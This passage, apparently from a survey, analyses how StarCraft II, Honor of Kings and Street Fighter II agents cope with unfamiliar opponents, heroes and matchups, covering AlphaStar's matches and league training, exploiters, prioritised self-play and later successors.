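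MaNa was a better test because he specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind ranked him among the ten best Protoss players in the world. He played on December 19, after the agents had trained for another week. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's data that the agents that beat MaNa won 94% of their games against those that beat TLO.

The agents differed in strategy. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one built many Disruptors, which sometimes damaged its own army, while others relied on large groups of Stalkers, mobile ranged units that can learn to teleport short distances. The agents also built more workers than professionals thought sensible and attacked enemies on high ground, which is usually a bad idea.

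In a post quoted by Fortune (2019), TLO wrote that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without any previous experience of it. MaNa later said that his lack of information had been AlphaStar's biggest advantage. He saw signs of an early attack, defended too heavily and neglected his economy, although AlphaStar never fully committed to its attacks. The players faced a different agent in every game, so neither could prepare properly. The ten wins are impressive, but each agent had to beat a human only once, before he had learned how it played.

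### Did AlphaStar win by clicking faster?

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed. Many viewers disagreed, and five days later DeepMind added a clarification to its post. TLO's figure was high because of how he used his keyboard, and AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

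Vinyals said the limit was 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower limits over longer periods. An agent could use all 50 actions allowed in five seconds within one second of a battle. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who found bursts of over 1,000 actions per minute lasting five seconds and even faster ones lasting fractions of a second. These figures seem to break the limit, but Vinyals said the game's own counter counts some actions more than once.

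Korzekwa made a more careful comparison by looking at what the actions were for. In the second game against MaNa, the human player's rate over his fastest five seconds was 615 actions per minute, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game.

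Korzekwa then examined 15 games between human professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa, without any misplaced clicks. Korzekwa's numbers are approximate because he judged by eye which actions belonged to a battle, but the gap is large enough to support his conclusion that speed substantially influenced the match.

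It's less clear why the limits were so loose. According to Boing Boing, Pietikäinen suspected that AlphaStar had picked up the human habit of needless clicking, and that DeepMind had to raise the limits to make room for it. The agents could then have used the extra actions in battle. One commenter on *Did AlphaStar just click faster* objected that this explanation works only if the agents learned to turn the needless clicks into useful ones. Vinyals did say that early agents with very low limits never learned to control individual units in battle, but this doesn't show that needless clicking was the cause.

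The dispute matters for strategy as well as fairness, because an agent with superior control can win with a poorly chosen army. In one December game, AlphaStar controlled Stalkers in three places at once and defeated MaNa's Immortals, heavily armoured Protoss units that normally beat Stalkers. An agent that can win such battles has less reason to scout for Immortals and build units that counter them. MaNa thought unit control was AlphaStar's greatest strength and the reason it won. He thought its worst weakness was its tendency to stick with basic units. The ten wins therefore don't show that AlphaStar could have chosen a suitable army if it had needed to.

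### How MaNa won the eleventh game

The December agents had the advantage of seeing every part of the map near their own units at once. For the live game, DeepMind used a new version that had to move a camera around like a human and could give orders only within the camera's view. DeepMind describes this version as a prototype that had trained for seven days.

AlphaStar started well and soon built a large army of Stalkers and sent it towards MaNa's base. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, MaNa then flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they began to do minor damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army around, and MaNa flew his units away as soon as the army arrived. When the army set out again, he brought them back. He repeated this until he had an Immortal-based army strong enough to win.

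Human players call this harassment and know several ways to counter it. AlphaStar could have left a few Stalkers at home, built defensive structures, continued its attack, or built a Phoenix, an aircraft that can shoot down other aircraft. Instead, according to a commenter on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, it ordered a second Oracle, an aircraft that can't attack anything in the air.

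This was an opponent shift. Like the split-pushing that beat OpenAI Five, the tactic was new only to the agent.

### Three explanations for the loss

Korzekwa considers three possible causes: too little training, the camera, and a weakness AlphaStar had always had. He suspects the first two mattered most. The live agent had trained for about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents usually lost to the ones that beat MaNa. It also seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, perhaps because it had to remember whatever was off screen.

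DeepMind's ratings cast some doubt on both of these explanations. In seven days of training, the camera version passed 7,000 MMR on the internal leaderboard. This was roughly the level of the agents that had beaten MaNa, and close to the rating of a version without the camera restriction. The camera version had trained against an existing league of strong agents, so it may have learned faster than the early agents. However, the ratings came from games against other agents. If none of them harassed its base as MaNa did, it could have earned a high rating without learning to defend against this.

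The best evidence that the weakness existed before DeepMind added the camera comes from TLO, who said after the event that the agents often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small attack. His comment supports this only if he had the December games in mind, but he was speaking about the agents in general and may have been thinking partly of the live game. Korzekwa also saw a later version of AlphaStar fail to abandon losing plans in online games, though that version had a camera too.

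The three causes could easily have worked together. The camera may have made it harder for the agent to defend its base while attacking, and more training might have helped it cope. MaNa had also gained experience from five earlier games, while the agent had learned nothing about him. Silver said it was hard to know which cause was responsible.

One game can't show why the tactic worked. It would be more informative for MaNa to repeat it several times against both a December agent and a camera agent with 14 days of training. If it worked against both, the camera and the short training time could not fully explain the result. DeepMind later called the January version preliminary and trained agents for all three races in a league that included exploiter agents to search for such weaknesses.

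## AlphaStar's league and the move to all three races

In October 2019, nine months after MaNa beat AlphaStar's camera version, DeepMind published a new version that played all nine matchups. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that it reached Grandmaster level with Protoss, Terran and Zerg on Battle.net, the game's official online service. DeepMind again trained it in a league, this time with exploiters.

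### Three networks for nine matchups

DeepMind trained one network per race, so each network had to learn three matchups. Its inputs included the race its opponent had picked, which let it choose a different opening against each race.

DeepMind trained twelve agents at the same time. Each of the three races had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. DeepMind later tested the main agents against people. All twelve agents began as networks that imitated human players, whereas the earlier league had started partly from agents left over from previous experiments. Training took 44 days and used 32 of Google's specialised chips for each agent. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as new opponents, and the league grew to almost 900 of these copies.

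AlphaStar trained on every matchup, so its online opponents could play in unfamiliar ways but could not choose an unfamiliar race. DeepMind avoided the problem of new matchups without finding out how well an agent would cope with one. Vinyals and colleagues report no games in which a network faced, or controlled, a race it had not trained with. They also don't report trying to teach one network all three races, the way OpenAI taught one network its 17 heroes.

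### Choosing opponents by win rate

To avoid wasting games on weak opponents, as fictitious self-play does, Vinyals and colleagues introduced prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to the agent's win rate against them. If the agent beats player $B$ with probability $w_B$, the system draws $B$ from a set of candidates $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

$$P(B)=\frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}}f(w_C)}$$

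where $f$ is one of two weighting functions:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p,\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x)$$

The first is the default and favours the opponents that are hardest for the agent to beat. A larger $p$ concentrates more of the games on those opponents, though the paper leaves its value open. The second favours opponents at about the agent's level.

Suppose there are three saved players, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With $p=2$, the first function gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The second gives 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each weight by its total gives the share of games:

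| Agent's win rate against the player | Fictitious self-play | PFSP with $(1-x)^2$ | PFSP with $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The second function helps when an agent is much weaker than its opponents. An agent that loses every game gets the same result whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. DeepMind used this function for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

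The default function handles rare weaknesses better. In a league of 900 saved players, a main agent might win 95% of its games against each of 899 players and only 10% against the last. Fictitious self-play would give that last player about one game in 900. PFSP with squared weights would give it 26% of the games, because its weight is 0.81 and the other 899 weights total only 2.25. As $p$ grows, the agent trains almost entirely against whichever opponent does best against it. Vinyals and colleagues therefore describe PFSP as improving an agent's worst result, and fictitious self-play as improving its average.

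These weights, like the scores used in OpenAI Five's training, can't add a strategy that no agent in the pool plays. DeepMind added the exploiters to find such strategies.

### What each kind of agent trained against

The types of agent differed in their opponents, in when the system saved a copy of them, and in how often it reset them to the network that imitated humans:

| Agent | Opponents | When the system saved a copy | Chance of a reset after saving |
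|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (3) | 35% self-play, 50% all saved players, 15% past main exploiters and saved main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | None |
| Main exploiter (3) | Main agents only | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | 100% |
| League exploiter (6) | All saved players | After winning over 70% of games against every saved player, or after 2 billion steps | 25% |

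Self-play here means games among the current main agents of all three races. The 15% share directly counters forgetting by bringing back saved main agents that the current one no longer beats. If there are no such agents and no strong past exploiters, those games become self-play too.

A main exploiter can succeed with a strategy that beats the current main agents, even if almost any other opponent would defeat it. The main agents then have to learn to counter that strategy. DeepMind compares this to a player whose friends practise particular strategies to expose that player's flaws. When an exploiter wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, the system gives it some games against their saved copies, chosen with the weighting that favours evenly matched opponents.

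League exploiters instead look for strategies that no saved player can beat. Main exploiters do not train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter can keep a strategy that has an obvious counter.

The resets stop the exploiters from refining a single trick indefinitely. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calculates from DeepMind's figures that a main exploiter restarted about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. The main agents never restarted, so each exploiter had about a day or two to catch up with an opponent that had been training for weeks.

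Vinyals and colleagues counted trios of players in the league that beat one another in a circle, each winning at least 70% of its games against the next. About 3 million such trios included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There were fewer main agents, but if each contributed 86 saved copies, as Han and colleagues estimate, they could have formed 2.8 million trios. New main agents therefore almost always beat older ones without losing to still older ones, and the cycles came from the exploiters.

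### How human build orders kept strategies varied

Exploiters alone would probably not have found most of the useful strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages the change. As with creep pulling in Dota 2, the agent is unlikely to discover by chance the long series of steps that would make aircraft worthwhile.

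DeepMind describes how a strategy can disappear during training. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and the agent concentrates its practice on those. The others then look worse because the agent has neglected them, so it uses them even less.

Human games helped AlphaStar in three ways. It first learned to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, then 16,000 wins by much stronger players. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged it from moving its action probabilities away from those of the imitating network. In some games, the main agents were also given a strategy from a human game and rewarded for following it.

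The target, which the paper calls $z$, listed the first 20 buildings and units the human had made, as well as the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The reward for the build order depended on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one list into another. If the target was Gateway, Gateway, Stargate and the agent built Gateway, Stargate, the distance would be 1. This reward and the one for the rest of the list were each active only 25% of the time. In the online games against people, DeepMind gave AlphaStar no target and let it choose its own strategy.

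Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data in smaller runs. They rated the agents in Elo, a measure of skill computed from game results, on a scale where an opponent that does nothing scores 0. An agent trained without any human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the target strategies as well raised it to 1,540. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning in these runs depended on keeping the agent close to human play during training.

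### How much the exploiters helped

Similar runs measured the effects of the exploiters and of the way the system chose opponents. These runs lasted only 10 billion steps, compared with roughly 190 billion for each agent in the full league.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

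Under the paper's rating formula, the 284-point gain from both kinds of exploiter means winning about three games in four. The population score compares whole leagues, with each league playing its own Nash mixture of agents. A league scores high if it can exploit its rivals without being easy to exploit itself. The score's rise from 6% to 62% suggests that the exploiters made the whole league more robust, as well as making the main agents stronger.

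Some of the gain in Elo may come from the choice of test opponents. These included 20 league exploiters and 20 early main agents from the full league, plus 17 agents with fixed strategies. A main agent that had trained with exploiters had probably met strategies like theirs before, unlike one from a league without exploiters.

The comparison of training opponents used main agents only. To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

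| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play reached almost the same Elo rating as the mixed method, but its agents typically lost more than half their games against at least one of their own past versions. Fictitious self-play and PFSP prevented most of this forgetting but learned more slowly. The mixed method combined the fast learning of self-play with PFSP's resistance to forgetting.

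All of these runs used Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. They are evidence that exploiters help against new strategies in that matchup, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller for Zerg against Terran. Vinyals and colleagues don't report whether training against several races made an agent more robust within a single matchup.

In another run, DeepMind raised the limit on the agent's actions, and its rating fell. This result is relevant to the dispute about whether the earlier AlphaStar won by clicking faster. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the agent may have spent its training on better control of its units instead of learning more varied strategies. Their explanation fits the worry that an agent with superhuman control has less reason to choose the right army.

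### A test against strategies kept out of the league

DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 agents from outside the league, each trained to follow a strategy the team had picked by hand. One such strategy was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player secretly builds defensive towers called Photon Cannons next to the enemy's base early in the game.

The authors' manuscript contradicts itself about the result. The main text says that the main agents did better against these opponents as training went on, but a figure caption says that a growing proportion of the 17 opponents beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, which would mean that the main agents got worse. The caption probably reverses the winners and losers, because it also presents the trend as evidence of robustness, which makes sense only if the main agents were improving.

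If so, league training helped the agents deal with strategies that DeepMind had deliberately kept out. The strategies were not completely unfamiliar, though, because they came from human play and the main agents had spent part of their training following human build orders. The 17 opponents had also learned by much the same methods as the main agents, and may have had similar habits in battle. A human who attempts a cannon rush can respond to the agent's mistakes in ways that none of those opponents had learned.

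### Grandmaster with all three races

The main test was on Battle.net, where AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. Battle.net's usual matchmaking system chose its opponents. DeepMind tested each race's network after imitation, after 27 days in the league and after all 44 days.

| Race | MMR after imitation only | MMR after 44 days in the league |
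|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of the roughly 90,000 active players on the European server, and league training raised this to 99.8%.

AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The game's own counter could record one of these as up to three actions, because a human selects a unit and gives it an order in separate steps. Even by that count, AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute with every race than its human opponents did. TLO, who had lost to the earlier version and then helped DeepMind set the new limits, thought its control was excellent but no longer superhuman.

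These are strong results, but they rest on only 30 games for each final network. Under the paper's formula, the chance that a player rated $r$ beats one rated $r_i$ is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r-r_i}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For 30 games against equally strong opponents, this implies a standard error of about 130 points. The gap of 227 points between Protoss and Terran could therefore easily be due to chance. The gap of 440 between Protoss and Zerg is harder to explain that way.

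There is even less evidence about individual matchups. Thirty games split evenly among three opposing races would leave ten per matchup, with a standard error of about 225 points. Vinyals and colleagues warn that the data by race are limited, but report that AlphaStar won every game as Protoss against Terran. If there were ten such games, an agent with a true win rate of 75% would still win them all about once in 18 attempts. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists a record of 11 wins and 3 losses in Protoss mirror matches against non-professional human players. AlphaStar could evidently play several matchups well, but there are too few games to rank all nine.

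DeepMind also avoided testing AlphaStar on new maps. Blizzard changed the maps for ranked games a few weeks before the experiment, and AlphaStar played only on the four of the seven that it had trained on. This wasn't unusual, since human players on Battle.net can also exclude some maps. But games on the other three could have shown how much of AlphaStar's skill depended on familiar maps.

The anonymity matters most for judging how AlphaStar copes with new strategies, because opponents normally didn't know they were facing it and so had little chance to study its habits and prepare. DeepMind stopped the test of the 27-day version early because people had identified the accounts after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. OpenAI Five Arena, where one team won ten games in a row, was a harder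 test in this respect.

### Humans still found gaps

AlphaStar still lost to some unusual strategies. Huang and colleagues reviewed the recordings DeepMind released and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with the cannon rush. The agent rarely scouted effectively, so it often didn't know what its opponent was planning. DeepMind had included the cannon rush in its own test with the 17 agents, so improvement on that test did not mean that AlphaStar could reliably defend against the strategy when a human used it.

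Han and colleagues describe another loss, in which a human player hid a Drone, a Zerg worker, where AlphaStar could not see it. AlphaStar tended to act as if the Drone no longer existed, whereas a person would probably have wondered where it had gone. AlphaStar then lost to an attack with workers and Spine Crawlers, which are Zerg defensive structures.

The professionals who knew AlphaStar best also noticed weaknesses. MaNa said he could still spot some, and TLO reported that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". TLO considered this a sign that the new camera limits were fair, but it also resembles the weakness MaNa exploited in January by repeatedly harassing AlphaStar's base.

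The recordings suggest that AlphaStar's play was more varied in some matchups than in others. Han and colleagues counted the units its Zerg agent built and found that it used only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens in its mirror matches. A few other units appeared only against Terran and Protoss. They thought varied strategies might be hard to discover in the Zerg mirror match, or might not be necessary there. They also thought that training with all three races had probably made the league as a whole more diverse.

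### A smaller league loses its variety

When Han and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tried to rebuild the league with less computing power, they found that it could be fragile. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. AlphaStar's league processed data about 50 times faster than theirs, but it also had to cover three races and four maps.

The league initially used DeepMind's design, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept improving, but within five days all the agents had settled on a few common types of ground unit. An earlier 20-day attempt had produced much the same result. The human build orders also stopped having much influence on the agents' strategies.

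Tencent would have needed more than ten days per exploiter to give each one as many training steps between resets as in AlphaStar's league. With fewer steps, an exploiter that restarted from human imitation could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. How well a reset rule works therefore depends on how much training an exploiter gets between resets.

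Han and colleagues responded by giving the exploiters a head start. They trained six versions of the imitating network on human games that featured particular units or strategies, and some exploiters began from these. Others continued from earlier exploiters that the main agent had not yet fully overcome. The team also wrote a few rules for the main agent to learn from, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after seeing enemy aircraft. Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units, and the main agent changed its army to suit the strategies of the exploiters it faced.

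The new exploiters also created a problem, because an agent that focuses on its hardest opponents can learn their particular habits too well. At one stage, a strong exploiter tended to wall off its base and then attack with aircraft. The main agent began to build anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a wall, even without any sign of aircraft. This was sensible against that exploiter but could waste resources against a human who built a wall for some other reason.

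TStarBot-X won all its games against a player in Battle.net's Diamond league, then nine of ten against two players from the higher Master league, though neither Master player normally played Zerg. It lost the other game because it could not deal properly with Lurkers, units that attack from underground. It responded with Overseers, which can detect Lurkers, but did not use them well.

### Exploiters with a plan, and a test of repeated play

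Another Tencent team, Huang and colleagues, built an agent called ROA-Star and challenged DeepMind's interpretation of its exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues had found that the main exploiters became less successful over time, and took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their own copy of AlphaStar, but thought the exploiters were getting worse at finding the remaining weaknesses. The explanations can both be true, but the human wins with the cannon rush show that AlphaStar's main agents still had weaknesses that its exploiters had not forced them to fix.

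ROA-Star's exploiters mostly followed chosen build orders instead of searching freely. Some started from the current main agent and refined a strategy that agent already won with. Others started from human imitation and practised a strategy the main agent had trouble carrying out. Huang and colleagues also trained a network to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and rewarded the agent for scouting that improved the prediction. In a test against one Stalker-based strategy, adding the prediction and the scouting reward to their copy of AlphaStar raised its win rate from 22% to 52%.

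The team then trained ROA-Star and the AlphaStar copy for ten days with equal computing power, and had both main agents play every saved agent from both leagues:

| Agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The copy's average looks respectable, but one opponent beat it in nearly every game, which shows that an agent can train with exploiters and still have a severe weakness. The original AlphaStar may not have been as vulnerable, since DeepMind trained it for longer and with far more computing power.

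After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played repeated games against opponents who could study it, a test missing from the Battle.net games. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players, each played 20 games against the same agent. They could watch recordings of their games between rounds, and the organisers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. All games were Protoss mirror matches on Kairos Junction.

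| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |

ROA-Star started well against all three players, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players never found a strategy that could beat it continuously, because its final win rate was at least 50% in each series. This is a generous reading, since the totals can't show who would have won another 20 games. The agent won at least three of its first five games against each player, so Jieshi and MacSed must each have won at least eight of the remaining 15.

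Still, ROA-Star did much better against professionals who had time to look for a flaw than an agent with a simple, repeatable one would have. It also defended successfully against a cannon rush by one of them. In a separate pair of short matches, it won three of five games against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player in the world. However, like the January version of AlphaStar, it had learned only one matchup on one map, so these results don't show how it would play against Terran or Zerg.

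Huang and colleagues also discuss another successor, StarCraft Commander, which performed about as well as professionals. It had no limit on its actions and acted much faster than people, which makes its results harder to interpret.

### StarCraft II agents in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work on StarCraft II uses language models instead of leagues. *Adaptive Command* (2025), one such paper, still cites ROA-Star for impressive results against professionals. The language-model agents mostly play against the game's built-in opponents. The strongest of these that doesn't cheat is level 7, called Elite, which AlphaStar could already beat after imitation alone. Levels 8 to 10 get unfair advantages such as extra vision.

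Some of this work gives a clearer view of individual matchups than the AlphaStar paper does. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, tested an agent called HIMA in all nine. Small language models trained on human games suggest plans, and a larger model combines them. At level 7, with 50 games per matchup, HIMA had these win rates:

| HIMA's race | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
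|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 48% | 68% | 82% |
| Zerg | 0% | 8% | 14% |
| Terran | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most earlier language-model agents had been tested only as Protoss against Zerg, which is HIMA's best matchup by a wide margin. Ahn and colleagues think HIMA did badly as Terran because that race needs more precise control of individual units, and HIMA mainly handles planning. HIMA had training data for all three races, so the table doesn't measure transfer to an unfamiliar race. But it shows how misleading a result from one matchup can be, even when an agent has trained for the others.

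Researchers still use narrow tests. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) combines a fast model that chooses actions with OpenAI's GPT-6, which makes longer-term plans. The system won both of its games at level 7 and lost its only game at level 8, all as Protoss against Zerg on one map. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports a 73% win rate at level 7 for a small language model after further training. It also compares agents with one another in all three mirror matches, with five games per pairing.

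The strongest recent results against built-in opponents come from AI systems that write a program to play the game. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), a coding agent developed a program through practice games, and the finished program then played without calling a model. The researchers tested each program in 16 games on maps it had not seen. Against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats, three programs by GPT-6 Astra won 16, 5 and 12 games, while those by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won none.

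The programs' results depended on the opponent they had practised against. GPT-6 Astra's best program developed at the highest difficulty won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. The programs it developed against Elite won most or all of their games at that level, but at most one in six at the highest. The highest-level opponent is stronger as well as different, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of a new strategy.

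None of these tests included human players, so they can't show whether the new systems match AlphaStar or ROA-Star. Beating the highest built-in difficulty isn't enough to show this, because TStarBot-X could do that after five days of league training and still lost a game to a Master player weeks later. In the original StarCraft, a different game with a long tradition of hand-written bots, bots written by AI models still trail the best human-written ones. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write a Protoss bot. GPT-6 Astra's bots did best overall, but won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written bots.

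## Honor of Kings, where transfer between heroes was measured

OpenAI and DeepMind published no games in which a trained agent met a hero or race from outside its training. Researchers at Tencent tested this directly in Honor of Kings, the company's mobile game, which had more than 100 million daily players in 2020. The game closely resembles Dota 2, and its standard form also has two teams of five heroes. To win, a team has to break through the enemy's towers and destroy the crystal in their base. The game had 101 heroes by October 2020.

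### Changing one side of the matchup

*Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released a one-on-one version of the game with 20 heroes for other researchers. The agent and its opponent can each play any hero, which makes 400 matchups, including 20 in which both play the same one.

The inputs and actions have the same format for every hero. The agent receives 491 numbers that describe both heroes, the creeps and the turrets. Every 133 milliseconds it chooses a button, such as "move", "normal attack" or "skill 1", and then a direction or target. A network trained with one hero can therefore control another without being modified, although "skill 1" may do something completely different for the new hero.

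Wei and colleagues trained an agent to play Diaochan, a mage, against another Diaochan, and it won 90% of its games. They then changed the hero on one side at a time, without training the agent further. In one test, the agent still played Diaochan but faced each of the other heroes. In the other, the agent controlled the other heroes against Diaochan. Each test ran for 98 rounds of matches and was repeated with five random seeds.

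The agent's win rate fell sharply in both tests. It fell to zero with two heroes, Peiqinhu and Shangguanwaner, whether the agent was playing against them or controlling them. This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent that plays one matchup well can fail completely in another.

The opponent in these tests was a behaviour tree, a program of hand-written rules that comes with the game. It plays at about Gold rank, the third lowest of eight, and an agent training on 512 processor cores could learn to beat it in about an hour. The game's developers wrote different rules for each hero, so changing the opponent's hero also changed how the opponent played. The first test therefore mixed matchup shift with opponent shift.

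The agent had apparently also trained against the behaviour tree. Wei and colleagues used self-play in other experiments, but they describe the training task for these tests as Diaochan against a Diaochan controlled by the behaviour tree. An agent that always faces the same script can learn tricks that work only against that script, and some of the drop may come from those tricks no longer working.

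Another experiment in the Diaochan mirror match changed the opponent's policy but not the heroes. Wei and colleagues trained agent A against the behaviour tree, then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A in every game but won only 81% of its games against the behaviour tree, compared with 91% for A. B's win rate also varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points compared with 3 for A. B had probably learned to exploit A's particular mistakes, which differed from the behaviour tree's. B still won most of its games against the behaviour tree, whereas the agent that met Peiqinhu won none.

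How well an agent transferred also depended on the hero it trained with. Wei and colleagues compared agents trained on five different mirror matches, and those trained as Luna or Buzhihuowu coped best with new opponents. The Buzhihuowu agent was also the best at controlling other heroes. Results from Diaochan alone therefore don't show how well one-hero agents transfer in general.

A win rate of zero is also hard to interpret here, because Diaochan might have little chance against Peiqinhu in a one-on-one game, however well the agent plays. To rule this out, researchers need to know how often an agent trained on this matchup would win it.

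### Unfamiliar opponents in Street Fighter II

*For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) makes this comparison in Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game. The agents always played Ryu and trained only against the game's scripted Ryu. They then played 20 games against each of 11 other scripted characters. Only the opponent's character changed, so the agents' own moves worked as before.

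The agents differed in how long they held each action before choosing the next. One of them, which chose the duration for itself, won 83% of its games against Ryu. The researchers later gave it 2 million steps of extra training against each new character separately, compared with 10 million in its original training. It had these win rates:

| Opponent | Before extra training | After extra training |
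|---|---|---|
| Guile | 100% | 100% |
| Ken | 10% | 5% |
| Chun-Li | 60% | 100% |
| Zangief | 65% | 90% |
| Dhalsim | 15% | 35% |
| E. Honda | 0% | 80% |
| Blanka | 5% | 100% |
| Balrog | 25% | 95% |
| Vega | 0% | 20% |
| Sagat | 0% | 5% |
| Bison | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 58% |

The characters lower in the table are harder opponents, which explains some of the pattern. But a similar agent trained from scratch against any one of them for 10 million steps could win every game. Ryu can therefore beat all of them, so the low win rates came from what the agent had failed to learn.

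Nguyen and colleagues found that their agents repeated the same few moves, which happened to work against the scripted Ryu. An agent that made only one decision per second won all 100 of its games against him, but won an average of 10% against the other characters. During the extra training, the agents again settled on one move, which differed by opponent. Each script seems to have had its own weakness, so the agents had to find a new move that worked each time. As in Honor of Kings, a new character also meant a new script, so these results can't show how an agent would do if the same skilled player switched characters.

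### Which change does more harm

Wei and colleagues report large drops for both kinds of change but don't say which was worse. A later project, *Hokoff* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), offers a better comparison because it includes a way to allow for differences in the heroes' strength. It studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded games without playing any itself. Each set of recordings contained 1,000 games played by AI models trained with reinforcement learning.

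The simplest agent learned only to imitate the recorded actions. Both sides always played the hero Luban in the one-on-one recordings and the same trio in the three-on-three recordings. Qu and colleagues then tested the imitator with randomly drawn heroes, first on its own side and then on the opponent's. They drew from five heroes for one-on-one games and from two heroes for each of the three roles in three-on-three games. Both sets included the heroes from training.

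They also recorded games in which an AI model played with heroes that varied in the same way, and these give a yardstick for how strong the heroes were. The results for the easier of two difficulty levels were:

| Heroes | Imitator, one-on-one | Recorded model, one-on-one | Imitator, three-on-three | Recorded model, three-on-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 33% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
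| Agent's own heroes vary | 6% | 23% | 17% | 74% |
| Opponent's heroes vary | 58% | 77% | 21% | 26% |

The imitator's win rates are misleading unless they are compared with the recorded model's. In one-on-one games, the imitator won more often against new heroes than against Luban, but so did the recorded model, because the other heroes were weaker than Luban. The higher win rate is therefore not evidence of excellent transfer. In three-on-three games, the imitator's win rate fell by about the same amount whether it played with the varied heroes or against them. The recorded model did very well with those heroes and badly against them, so the imitator fell further short of it when playing with them.

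When its own heroes changed, the imitator won only about a quarter as many games as the recorded model in both one-on-one and three-on-three games. When the opponent's heroes changed, it won about three-quarters as many in one-on-one and four-fifths as many in three-on-three.

Even the 6% win rate in one-on-one games may overstate how well the imitator transferred to other heroes. If the tests drew the five heroes equally often, the imitator played Luban in a fifth of them. Winning its usual 33% of those games would give it nearly 7% overall, so it may have won almost nothing with the other four heroes. All five are marksmen, who do heavy damage from a distance, so the imitator may have been unable to handle even a change to a fairly similar hero.

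This fits Wei and colleagues' explanation that a new hero changes the meaning of the agent's actions. If the opponent switches heroes, the agent may misjudge the danger, but its own skills still work as before. If the agent switches, it may press "skill 2" at the right moment for Luban's second skill and waste the new hero's, because it can see which buttons are available but not what they do.

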